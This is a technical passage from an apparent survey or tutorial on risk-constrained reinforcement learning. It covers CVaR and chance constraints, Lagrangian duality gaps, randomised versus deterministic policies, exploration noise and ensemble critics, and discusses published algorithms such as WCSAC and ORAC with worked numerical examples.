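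Memory also makes the best policy easier to find. Mannor and Tsitsiklis provide algorithms that run in a reasonable time if the agent can remember its accumulated reward and the numbers involved are small integers. If the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem remains NP-hard even with small numbers. More than a decade later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem as lacking an efficient solution method, and proposed one.

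Variance limits can also produce perverse behaviour. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the average. An agent with a limit on the variance of cost could likewise add needless violations to an episode that started well. A CVaR limit gives no such incentive, because adding cost to an episode never lowers its excess over a threshold.

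Tail constraints still pose computational difficulties. An agent might follow a fixed route with several optional shortcuts, each with a known reward and cost, and have an almost-sure budget for the total cost. Choosing which shortcuts to take is then the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items a bag can carry, which is also NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable when the costs are small whole numbers, because a program can then list every possible remaining budget, as the enlarged state does.

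### When a multiplier can find the right policy

A safety multiplier replaces the constrained problem with a penalised one. For mean constraints, the right multiplier in principle makes the best value of the penalised objective equal to the best return that the constraint allows. Lee and colleagues credit Paternain and colleagues with proving that constrained reinforcement learning has this property, called zero duality gap, under mild conditions.

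The corridor shows what can go wrong with CVaR. Suppose that the shortcut earns 5 more in reward than the detour, and that the budget for the CVaR at level 0.1 is again 15. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/36 and earns an extra $5/36 \approx 0.14$ on average. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the agent instead maximises

$$5p - \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(p) - 15\big).$$

The CVaR rises steeply from 10 to 100 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1/2, then stays at 100. The best response is always to take the shortcut if $\lambda$ is below 1/18, and never to take it if $\lambda$ is above 1/18. At exactly 1/18, these two policies tie and every probability in between is worse, so no multiplier makes $p = 1/36$ the best response. The penalised objective at the tie is $5/18 \approx 0.28$, twice the achievable return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. An algorithm that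 adjusted $\lambda$ in response to violations could keep switching between a policy that is too cautious and one that is much too dangerous.

With the averaged criterion, everything in this problem is linear in $p$, so there is no duality gap. A multiplier would find the exact optimum for that criterion, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability 1/18 and earns 0.28 in extra return. But the constraint was meant to limit the true CVaR, which is 20 for this policy.

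Fixing the threshold removes the gap without changing the problem. At $t = 10$, the constraint becomes $10 + 180p \le 15$, which is linear. The right multiplier is now 1/36, and the penalised objective equals the true optimum, 5/36. Lee and colleagues' result has the same structure for optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and has a similar threshold form. They show that there is no duality gap for each fixed threshold if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). They then search over thresholds outside the multiplier problem.

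The order matters. Ying and colleagues write their problem with the threshold inside, so that for each multiplier one chooses the policy and the threshold together. If both choices were exact, this would be the same as penalising the CVaR itself, and in the corridor the gap would return. (Their algorithm updates everything gradually, so it need not behave like the exact version.)

To get an exact result for the whole search, Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds throughout an interval of thresholds around the best one. This is true in the corridor, where the best threshold is 10 and always taking the detour meets the constraint with room to spare for any threshold between about 9.4 and 15. In a real task, nobody knows the interval in advance, so they search over all thresholds and note that a reasonable first guess improves the chances. If the policy is a neural network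 that can only approximate the ideal one to within $\epsilon$, a gap of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ may remain.

The theorem also concerns the risk of a single step, not the cost of the episode. In a finite problem, the argument for a fixed threshold extends to the episode's total cost if the policy can observe its allowance, because the expected excess is then an ordinary expected cost. Searching over thresholds remains difficult in both versions. Lee and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the threshold bring little improvement, and a threshold of 60 is such a point in the two-stage example. Each update also requires a nearly optimal policy for the current threshold and multiplier, so training takes a lot of computation. They say it is an open problem whether the duality result holds without the extra assumption.

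## Random action choice: when it helps and when it adds risk

An agent that only maximises its expected return never needs a stochastic policy. If one action is best in a state, mixing in another lowers the expected return, and if two are equally good, either will do. A stochastic policy can help when there is a cost budget, because the most rewarding action may exceed the budget while the next best leaves part of it unused. Choosing randomly between the two can use up the rest.

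### Using up the budget

In the slippery corridor, let the shortcut earn a return of 10 and the detour 4, with a budget of 15. The mean cost is 20 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour, so always taking the shortcut breaks a mean constraint and always taking the detour earns only 4. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ has a mean cost of $10 + 10p$ and a mean return of $4 + 6p$. Its best choice is $p = 1/2$, for a return of 7. The two tail constraints from the previous section allow much less:

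| What must be at most 15 | Highest shortcut probability | Mean return | Chance of a slip | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1/2 | 7 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| CVaR of complete episodes | 1/36 | 4.17 | 1 in 180 | 15 |
| CVaR of each action | 0 | 4 | none | 10 |

The need for randomisation under a mean constraint is a classic result in Altman's 1999 book. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on several of the book's results, gives an example in which the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint earns no more of the main reward than the worst policy. An agent on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward but $-1$ on a second reward, whose average must not be negative. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. If a fraction $\beta$ of episodes start on the left, and $\beta$ is above 1/2,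 the agent should stay there with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is 1/3 when $\beta$ is 0.6 and 3/4 when it is 0.8.

How the agent should act on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, because those episodes create the slack in the constraint that the risky moves use up. A mean cost budget works the same way, so low costs in easy layouts can offset the high costs of dangerous behaviour in hard ones.

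The agent needs very little randomness. An occupancy measure must satisfy one balance equation per state, because the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it (counting starts and endings). Each budget adds one more condition. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive entries than conditions. Each visited state needs a positive entry for at least one action, so $K$ budgets allow at most $K$ extra actions across all states. With a single budget, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

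*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies such a bound, taken from Altman's theorems, to assigning patients to treatments, where randomisation is normal practice. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves an equivalent bound for long-run average costs, with at most $K$ states that need randomisation. These bounds count states and actions, so they don't limit how often a policy randomises. A robot that keeps returning to the same junction randomises again on each visit, and *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) notes that such a policy may randomise infinitely often. The paper describes other optimal policies for which the number of constraints also limits the randomisation along any single trajectory.

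A safety multiplier doesn't determine the coin's probability by itself. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the shortcut scores $10 - 0.6 \times 20 = -2$ and the detour scores $4 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, so every value of $p$ gives the same score. The blog post calls the argument that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one "seriously flawed" for this reason. There is no duality gap here, but the penalised objective gives the correct policy the same score as one that always takes the shortcut.

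The entropy term in soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness with weight $\beta$, helps with this. The best response to a multiplier becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 10\lambda)/\beta}},$$

which changes smoothly as $\lambda$ rises, so the multiplier can settle at a value that gives the required mixture. Without this term, a small change in $\lambda$ would flip the robot from one route to the other.

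### What a coin toss cannot do

Choosing actions at random can increase return, but it never improves safety. Suppose the agent makes all its random draws before the episode begins, one for every state and time step it might meet. It then follows a deterministic policy for that episode, and its outcomes have the same distribution as if it had drawn each action when needed. Any stochastic policy that depends only on the state and the time step is therefore equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random before each episode.

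The lottery's mean cost is the average of the mean costs of those policies, and the same is true of the probability of exceeding a given cost. Its CVaR is at least as high as the average of their CVaRs, by the threshold argument in the previous section. On each of these measures, then, at least one deterministic policy in the lottery is as safe as the lottery itself. (This assumes that the environment does not try to predict the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who never randomises is easy to beat.)

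Mixing can even make the tail worse than that of every policy in the mixture, as with the two routes that each had a CVaR of 10 but had 14.5 when mixed. This is bad for an agent that wants to keep costs down, but would suit one that wanted a large upper tail. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that the best policy for maximising the CVaR of rewards may have to randomise, though in at most one state. The paper explains that random choices make the system's behaviour more diverse, which suits a risk seeker.

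### Lotteries over disasters

The mean constraint allows the corridor robot to toss a coin between a safe detour and a dangerous shortcut, and the robot then slips in one episode in ten. The coin reduces how often the robot takes the shortcut but not how dangerous the shortcut is. Each trip through the shortcut has an expected cost of 20, which is over the budget, and the policy meets the constraint only because the detours lower the average.

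Choosing each robot's route by coin flip seems fine if the costs are repair bills for a fleet of a thousand robots, because the owner pays the total, and sending half the fleet through the corridor and half on the detour would have the same expected cost. But if a slip injures someone in the corridor, that person doesn't benefit from other robots taking the detour, and the coin flip looks more like a way around the budget.

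Replacing the mean with CVaR makes the lottery much less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that a slip costs 10,000 instead of 100. The CVaR constraint then allows a slip in about one episode in 20,000, so the robot may take the shortcut about once in 4,000 episodes, which raises its average return by 0.0015. However large the cost of a slip, the budget allows some positive probability of one, and the optimal policy will use that probability if the riskier route has even a slightly higher return. Because this policy is optimal under the criterion, a designer who finds it unacceptable needs to change the criterion rather than improve the optimiser.

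One alternative is to require that the constraint still hold after the random choice has been made. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies constraints that must hold at every history the agent can reach, and proves that a deterministic policy can then be optimal. The proof splits a stochastic policy into policies that each take a single action at the point of choice. If one of these later broke the constraint, it would do so at a history reachable only through its own action, so the others could not compensate. Every policy in the mixture must therefore satisfy the constraint by itself, and the agent can use the one with the highest return. In the corridor, the robot must take the detour even under a mean budget of 15, because the expected cost is 20 once it has chosen the shortcut.

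There are also practical objections to randomisation. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability, and notes that controlled pseudorandom numbers would solve only the reproducibility problem. It would still be hard to explain to an accident inquiry that the car chose the faster road because of a random number.

However, ruling out randomisation makes the optimisation harder. The blog post proves that it is NP-hard to check whether any deterministic policy meets a set of mean constraints. The proof uses a map of cities on which a deterministic policy picks one road out of each city. The constraints fix how often the agent must return to its starting city, and it can meet them only by visiting every other city exactly once in between. Finding such a route is a well-known hard problem. If randomisation is allowed, the same check is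 a linear program. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, shows that an algorithm can still approximate the best deterministic policy in a reasonable time, for both expected-cost and almost-sure budgets.

### Constraints on the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens but, like value at risk, does not account for how bad it is. If at most 5 percent of episodes in the corridor may cost more than 15, the robot is allowed to slip in 5 percent of episodes, so it can take the shortcut with probability 1/4 and earn 5.5.

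Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, in general, a coin toss between two actions in each state is enough for an optimal policy. Their constraint requires that, from any safe state, the agent stay safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The pair of actions and the coin's bias can differ from state to state. If each action is plotted as a point, with its probability of staying safe on one axis and its expected return on the other, mixtures of actions fill the shape between the points, and the best mixture that satisfies the constraint lies on an edge connecting two of them. When $\delta$ is zero, a deterministic policy is enough, because every action in the mixture must then be completely safe and the agent can use the best one.

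(Shen and colleagues also describe Altman as having shown that the optimal policy under an expected cost budget is always stochastic, when states and actions are countable. That is too strong. In the corridor with a budget of 20, the best policy is always to take the shortcut.)

In their numerical example, a point moves from one corner of a map to a goal while random disturbances affect its movements. Dangerous regions lie on the way, with a gap between them. At a violation probability of 17 percent, a deterministic policy goes around the regions and earns a mean reward of 0.8667, while the flipping policy earns 1.8259. The flipping policy sometimes goes through the gap, and offsets the extra risk by staying further from the regions when it goes around them. The advantage disappears at about 22 percent, where the constraint becomes loose enough for a deterministic policy to use the gap every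 time.

For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train a policy with an existing algorithm at each of several cost limits, then use a linear program to find the best mixture of two of these policies. They tested this on Safety Gym's *PointGoal2* task with five random seeds. The mixture improved the return only where the curve of return against cost limit was convex, meaning that each further unit of cost added more return than the last.

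These experiments provide little evidence about rare harm because the algorithms limited expected cost, and the limits ranged from about 60 to 180. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so an expected number of 0.05 guarantees a violation probability of at most 5 percent. A limit of 60 gives no useful bound on that probability. Mixing policies with different mean costs also increases the spread of cost across episodes. If half the episodes come from a policy with a mean cost of 60 and half from one with a mean of 180, the overall mean is 120, and the choice of policy alone contributes a standard deviation of 60.

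How often the agent randomizes also matters. The linear program averages the returns and safety of two complete policies, which is correct if the agent picks one at random at the start of the episode and keeps it. The published procedure instead picks again at every time step. If one policy passes a hazard on the left and the other on the right, an agent that switches between them at random may go straight into it. Even when that doesn't happen, picking once and picking at every step can produce very different cost distributions, as the two coins did in the previous section.

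When a chance constraint applies to the cumulative cost of a whole episode, memory and randomness are both useful. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on parameters of the trajectory as well as the current state. But an agent that remembers its past cost can also notice when it has exceeded the limit. Further violations in that episode then add no penalty, because the episode already counts as a failure, whereas a CVaR constraint would still penalise them. Yi, Lu and Wu (2026) study how to find the best deterministic policy under probabilistic limits on cumulative cost in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

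### Noise at the edge of a cliff

So far, the agent has deliberately randomized between two sensible routes. But most of the randomness in a learning agent's actions is for exploration, and near a hazard it can directly cause harm.

The usual teaching example is a grid with a cliff along one side. In the version from O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, every step has a reward of $-1$, and stepping off the cliff has a reward of $-100$ and sends the agent back to the start. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability 0.1 it picks one of the four directions at random, so each move has a 2.5 percent chance of being a random step towards the cliff.

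Suppose the shortest route passes through ten squares next to the cliff. The agent then falls on about 22 percent of attempts, since $1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$. A route one row further from the edge takes only two more steps, and the agent falls only after two accidental steps toward the cliff in a row, which lowers the probability to roughly 0.6 percent.

Two standard learning algorithms choose different routes because they have different targets for the value of an action:

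$$\text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a).$$

In SARSA, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, including any random move. The lesson *Temporal Difference Learning* explains that this lowers the value of squares near the cliff, so the agent learns to avoid them. The Q-learning target assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards, which makes the edge seem harmless. The agent therefore learns the shortest route, and keeps falling from it as long as it explores.

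SARSA's route is much better if the random moves continue after training. If they stop, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge without falling and arrives two steps earlier. Like SARSA, the cost critics described earlier draw the next action from the current policy. A high predicted tail cost may therefore reflect a dangerous place, or only an agent that is still exploring near one.

### A minimum amount of randomness

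WCSAC limits CVaR and also requires the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, to average at least $h$ at each time step. If entropy falls below $h$, the algorithm raises the weight on entropy in the actor's loss.

For a policy that draws each action from a Gaussian, this is a minimum amount of noise. The entropy of a single action dimension with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e})$, so a minimum of $h$ per dimension means

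$$\sigma \ge \frac{e^{h}}{\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx 0.24\,e^{h}.$$

The standard deviation must be at least 0.089 with $h = -1$ and at least 0.012 with $h = -3$. Because the requirement is an average over the states visited at each step, the agent can act precisely next to a hazard if it acts more randomly elsewhere. An agent that spends most of its time among hazards is less able to do this.

A minimum entropy $h$ can make a tail constraint impossible to meet. In the corridor, the optimal policy under the CVaR constraint takes the shortcut with probability 1/36 and has an entropy of about 0.13. If $h$ is 0.325, the robot has to take each route at least 10% of the time. Its lowest possible CVaR is then 28, almost twice the budget, and no value of the safety multiplier can lower it.

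Yang and colleagues argue for some entropy because the best policy in a constrained problem may be stochastic and because exploration is essential early in training. But they prefer relatively deterministic policies for safety, and advise setting the entropy requirement $h$ low in safety-critical domains or omitting it. This advice is sound, but their argument from constrained optimisation is weaker than it seems. Under their formal definition of safety, which limits the CVaR of every action separately, randomisation gains nothing in a problem with one decision, like the corridor. It helps there only under the averaged constraint that the multiplier enforces. Exploration is the better reason for entropy, and it does not require the final policy to be random.

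### Training with noise and deploying without it

Many developers train a stochastic policy and then deploy a deterministic one that always takes the mean of the learned action distribution, or the most likely action if the actions are discrete. Training applies the constraint to the stochastic policy's costs, so it doesn't guarantee that the deployed policy will meet the constraint.

Turning off the noise at deployment often makes the policy safer. Suppose a robot must pass a hazard while noise moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm. To keep its chance of touching the hazard to 1 percent, it learns to aim for a clearance of about 23 cm. With the noise off, it passes at that distance and never touches the hazard. The deployed policy is safer than the constraint required, but probably slower than necessary.

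A policy that meets its cost budget in training can exceed it in use if the deployed robot always takes the most likely action. In the corridor, with a mean budget of 18, the best stochastic policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.8. The deployed robot would take the shortcut every time, for a mean cost of 20.

The tail can change much more than this. For example, a robot might drive into a hazard in every episode, where its mean action pushes it against a wall at a cost of 1 per step. In training, the action noise frees it with probability 0.2 at each step, so it stays for five steps on average. The CVaR of its cost-return at level 0.1 is then about 15, within a budget of 25. Without the noise, the robot never gets out, and its cost-return can reach several hundred.

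A developer can also change the action distribution at deployment by using a reward critic to reweight actions. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) does this to improve policies learned from recorded data. The agent samples several actions from its policy, gives each a weight of $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the critic's predicted return and $\beta$ is a fixed setting, and draws one of them according to the weights. The method was designed to raise rewards and has no cost budget. Applied to the tail-safe corridor policy with $\beta = 1$ and many samples, it would multiply the odds of the shortcut by $e^6$, or about 403, raising the shortcut probability from 1/36 to 0.92 and the CVaR from 15 to 100.

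*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyzes theoretically when removing the noise is justified. It treats the trained policy as a deterministic policy plus noise, applied to either the actions or the policy's parameters, and studies whether training converges to the best deterministic policy. Where the noise is applied affects the spread of cost in training, because action noise is redrawn at every step and partly averages out, whereas a disturbed parameter usually keeps its value for a whole episode. The paper shows that the amount of noise creates a trade-off between the number of samples needed for training and the performance of the deployed policy. The hazard example suggests a reason for this trade-off. With half the noise, the robot would learn to leave only 12 cm, closer to the best deterministic route, but it would explore less with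 each attempt.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to problems with constraints. It derives how many samples the C-PG algorithm needs to guarantee that the policy satisfies its constraints and is optimal once the noise is removed. The guarantee covers the final policy, which is the one people deploy, and not only an average over the training run.

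"Optimal" here means best among deterministic policies. In the corridor with a mean budget of 15, the best deterministic policy earns 4, while the coin toss earns 7. Working with the tail of the cost instead of its expected value would also require more precision. If removing the noise changes an episode's cost by 1 on average, the mean can move by at most 1, but the CVaR at level 0.1 can move by as much as 10.

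### Sampling in language models

In a language model, the spread in cost can come entirely from the policy. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Each transition only appends the chosen token to the text, so it involves no chance. If the prompt is fixed, the model uses no external tools and a fixed rule scores the finished text for safety, the starting and transition terms from the earlier decomposition are both zero, and all the variance in cost comes from sampling tokens. Sakib's office assistant was different because its tools could fail at random.

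Small probabilities add up over a long response. If each of 500 tokens has a one in a thousand chance of turning the text towards something harmful, this happens in about 39 percent of responses. Many systems exclude very unlikely tokens when they generate text, which would remove this risk. Always choosing the most likely token removes the spread, but not necessarily the harm. Suppose a model that samples its tokens answers a dangerous request 55 percent of the time and refuses 45 percent of the time. If the first token determines which it does, always choosing the most likely token makes it answer every time.

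During fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its use, a tail constraint differs from a mean constraint only if the safety cost measures severity, so that one detailed set of instructions for a weapon counts for more than several rude remarks. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, limiting its CVaR to a value below 1 only sets a stricter limit on the mean, as with the single-step costs in the previous section.

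When prompts vary, the prompt acts as a random starting state, and a few prompts may produce most of the worst responses. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging would understate this tail, just as averaging over starting layouts does for a robot.

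## Telling chance apart from ignorance

Suppose a robot always takes the shortcut through the slippery corridor, where a slip costs 100. In one building, engineers have measured the slip probability as 0.2. In another, they know only that it is either 0 or 0.4, and consider both equally likely. The next episode ends in a slip with probability 0.2 in either building, so the predicted cost distributions are identical, with a mean of 20 and a CVaR at level 0.1 of 100. One episode therefore cannot separate the two cases.

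The difference appears when the robot repeats the trip. Let $p$ be the slip probability and $K$ the number of slips in 100 episodes. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[100\,p(1-p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(100\,p).$$

In the first building, the second term is zero and the variance is 16, so the standard deviation is 4. In the second building, the first term is 12, the average of 0 and 24, and the second term is 400, because the expected number of slips is either 0 or 40. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{412}$, or about 20.3. The worst tenth of such batches averages about 27 slips in the first building and about 47 in the second.

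The engineers can also learn more from experience in the second building than in the first, where another hundred trips would tell them almost nothing new. If the robot slips even once in the second building, they know the slip probability there is 0.4. If it makes ten trips without slipping, the chance that the probability is 0.4 falls from 50 percent to 0.6 percent. If the floor turns out to be safe, the robot can use the shortcut indefinitely without slipping.

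The equal odds are an assumption. Badings and colleagues argue that if we know only the range of a quantity, and not how likely each value is, we have no logical justification for treating it as random. We can instead plan for the worst value in the range, here a slip probability of 0.4, which gives a mean cost of 40. An optimist who wanted to explore would plan for the best value, a slip probability of zero.

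### What the spread of one critic measures

After thousands of trips in the first building, a good quantile critic predicts a cost of zero for the lower 80 percent of its quantiles and 100 for the rest. This distribution is wide even though there is almost nothing left to learn. A critic that has seen only five trips, none with a slip, may predict zero at every quantile. Its distribution is as narrow as possible, yet five trips without a slip happen about a third of the time when the slip probability is 0.2.

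The width of one critic's distribution therefore does not measure ignorance. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, explain that the width mostly reflects chance after training but can mix chance and ignorance early on. Some exploration methods still give the agent a bonus for actions with a wide predicted distribution. Such a bonus could keep attracting the robot to the slippery corridor, where the distribution stays wide however often the robot slips.

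### Disagreement among critics

The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of critics with the same design but different random initial weights. Training pulls their predictions together for states and actions that appear often in the data. Elsewhere the predictions still depend on the initial weights, so they tend to disagree. With $N$ quantiles per critic, Kanazawa and colleagues measure ignorance by

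$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_m\big[C^{(m)}_{\tau_i}(s,a)\big],$$

where $C^{(m)}_{\tau_i}$ is critic $m$'s estimate of the quantile at level $\tau_i$. The variance runs across critics, one quantile at a time. They apply the formula to rewards, but it works the same way for costs.

For the second building, two ideal critics, one for each possible slip probability, would have means of 0 and 40 and variances of 0 and 2,400. The variance of a single episode's cost is 1,600, of which 1,200 comes from chance (the average of the critics' variances) and 400 from ignorance (the variance of their means). In the first building, all 1,600 comes from chance.

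The formula for $U$ gives 1,000 for the same two critics because it also includes differences in the shapes of their distributions. This is useful for tail constraints, since two critics can have the same mean but different worst cases. But $U$ and the average of the critics' variances do not add up to the total variance, so their ratio is not the share of uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

Disagreement among critics is a weaker signal of ignorance than the formula implies. The critics learn from the same data, so they can share the same error. In Kanazawa and colleagues' method, they also share a training target, which is the average prediction of slowly updated copies of all the critics. Suppose the robot has left its dock thousands of times but is about to choose a route it has never tried. The critics may disagree widely about the cost of that route. But they will come to agree about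 the cost of leaving the dock, because they all train towards the same average there, even though that cost depends on the untried route. Their disagreement therefore indicates how unfamiliar an action is, but may not reflect ignorance about what follows it.

An ensemble also cannot reveal that a sensor is missing. If the robot cannot detect whether the floor is wet, more data will bring every critic to the same slip probability, and their disagreement will vanish.

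More critics do not always help. Kanazawa and colleagues tested their method on a task without randomness, in which an agent must find a small ball inside a large cube. Over 24 runs, the average return was −12.7 with two critics, −8.8 with three and −15.1 with ten. The ordinary algorithm, which has a single critic, scored −12.4. The researchers could not explain the poor result with ten. On a one-legged hopping robot, the return was 1,382 with two critics and 1,632 with three.

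### Why tail estimates need more episodes

Estimating a tail takes more data than estimating a mean, because most episodes fall outside the tail. At level 0.1, the tail average uses only ten of every hundred episodes. An event with probability 0.01 per episode has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of never occurring in 100 episodes, and it takes about 300 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

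The threshold form of CVaR shows how large the error is. If $t$ is the value at risk, the standard error of the CVaR estimated from $n$ independent episodes is, for large $n$, about

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big[(C-t)^+\big]}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the motor fault costs 200, occurs in one episode in a hundred and is the only source of cost, the true mean is 2 and the true CVaR at level 0.1 is 20. With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 2 for the mean and 20 for the CVaR. The estimated CVaR is zero if no fault occurs, 20 if one does and 40 if two do. The policy's true CVaR is within a budget of 25, but its estimated CVaR exceeds that budget 26 percent of the time. If the fault probability were 0.02, the true CVaR would be 40, but the policy would still pass the test 40 percent of the time.

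A guarantee for any sample size follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a recorded distribution is likely to be from the true one. If costs lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the CVaR is at most

$$\frac{B}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a speed-limited robot's episodes can cost up to 1,000, then 100 episodes give an error bound of about 1,360 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1,000. Reducing the bound to 5 would take about 7.4 million episodes, compared with 74,000 for the mean. The guarantee is pessimistic because it must hold for every possible distribution. For large samples, the standard error is at most $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\alpha$ in the worst case, rather than $1/\alpha^2$ as the guarantee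 implies.

These figures are for a single fixed policy, but each policy runs for far fewer episodes during training. A critic partly compensates, because one episode may contain many encounters with hazards, but it cannot learn about a fault that has never occurred.

### When caution stops exploration

A tail constraint, which limits the worst outcomes, can make this shortage of data worse. If the critic overestimates an action's cost, the agent avoids the action and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the error, as it would if the critic had underestimated the cost. The constraint makes overestimation more likely to rule out a good action, because a few inflated upper quantiles are enough to do so.

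McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a small maze called GuardedMaze. A short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard may stand, and the agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. Crossing that spot costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard. A longer path always costs 4. The agent loses one point of reward at each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal.

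The budget is 5 and the CVaR level is 0.05. The short path has a mean cost of 3.8 if the guard is present in 10 percent of episodes and 4.7 at 15 percent, but its CVaR is 20 in both cases. It therefore satisfies a constraint on the mean but violates the tail constraint, which requires the long path. WCSAC, the tail-constrained form of soft actor-critic, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost. An agent that wanders until time runs out incurs no cost, so it satisfies the constraint without reaching the goal.

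Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), is optimistic about ignorance and cautious about chance. It trains several quantile cost critics independently on the same data. For each quantile level $\tau_k$, let $\mu_k$ be the average of their estimates and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation. The optimistic estimate is

$$\hat q_k(s,a) = \mu_k(s,a) - \beta_C\,\sigma_k(s,a),$$

and averaging $\hat q_k$ over the tail levels gives an optimistic CVaR. For the return, ORAC uses two critics and adds $\beta_R$ times their standard deviation to their mean. (The published formula for that standard deviation omits a square, without which it would always be zero.)

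In the maze there are two cost critics and $\beta_C = 2$. Suppose one critic estimates every tail quantile of the little-used long path's cost at 4 and the other at 10. The average CVaR is 7, which is over the budget, but the standard deviation is 3, so the optimistic CVaR is $7 - 2\times 3 = 1$, which gives the agent a reason to try the path. If both critics have learned that the short path has a CVaR of 20, its optimistic CVaR is also 20, and the agent still avoids that path. The optimism about the long path disappears as both critics' estimates converge to its true cost of 4.

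ORAC uses these estimates only to collect data. At each step it shifts the centre of the policy's action distribution towards higher optimistic return and lower optimistic tail cost. A limit on how far the exploring policy may depart from the learned one shrinks to zero over training. The weight on cost is the safety multiplier plus the difference between the optimistic CVaR and the budget, with a minimum of zero. The learned policy and the critics follow the ordinary WCSAC updates.

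McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean, took the short path every time.

| Guard probability | Runs that found the long path, WCSAC | ORAC | Average steps needed, WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 308,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 425,000 | 263,000 |

McCarthy and colleagues count a failed run as 500,000 steps, so their average step counts mix speed with failure rate. Without the failed runs, WCSAC averaged 180,000 steps and ORAC 230,000 at a guard probability of 0.15, so WCSAC was faster when it worked. At 0.10, WCSAC averaged 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000. ORAC's clear advantage is that it gets stuck less often. Ten runs is a small sample, but this advantage is large at both settings.

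Results on Safety-Gymnasium's *PointGoal1* and *PointButton1* are much less clear. McCarthy and colleagues used a budget of 10, episodes of at most 400 steps and ten training runs, each followed by 100 test episodes.

| Task and CVaR level | Return, WCSAC | Return, ORAC | CVaR of cost, WCSAC | CVaR of cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1*, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
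| *PointGoal1*, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| *PointButton1*, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| *PointButton1*, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

McCarthy and colleagues describe these results as considerable improvements, but every difference between the two algorithms lies within the reported ranges. Both algorithms incur far lower costs than SAC-Lagrangian, whose mean cost was 15.5 on the first task and 19.7 on the second. That comparison supports the tail constraint but provides little evidence about optimism.

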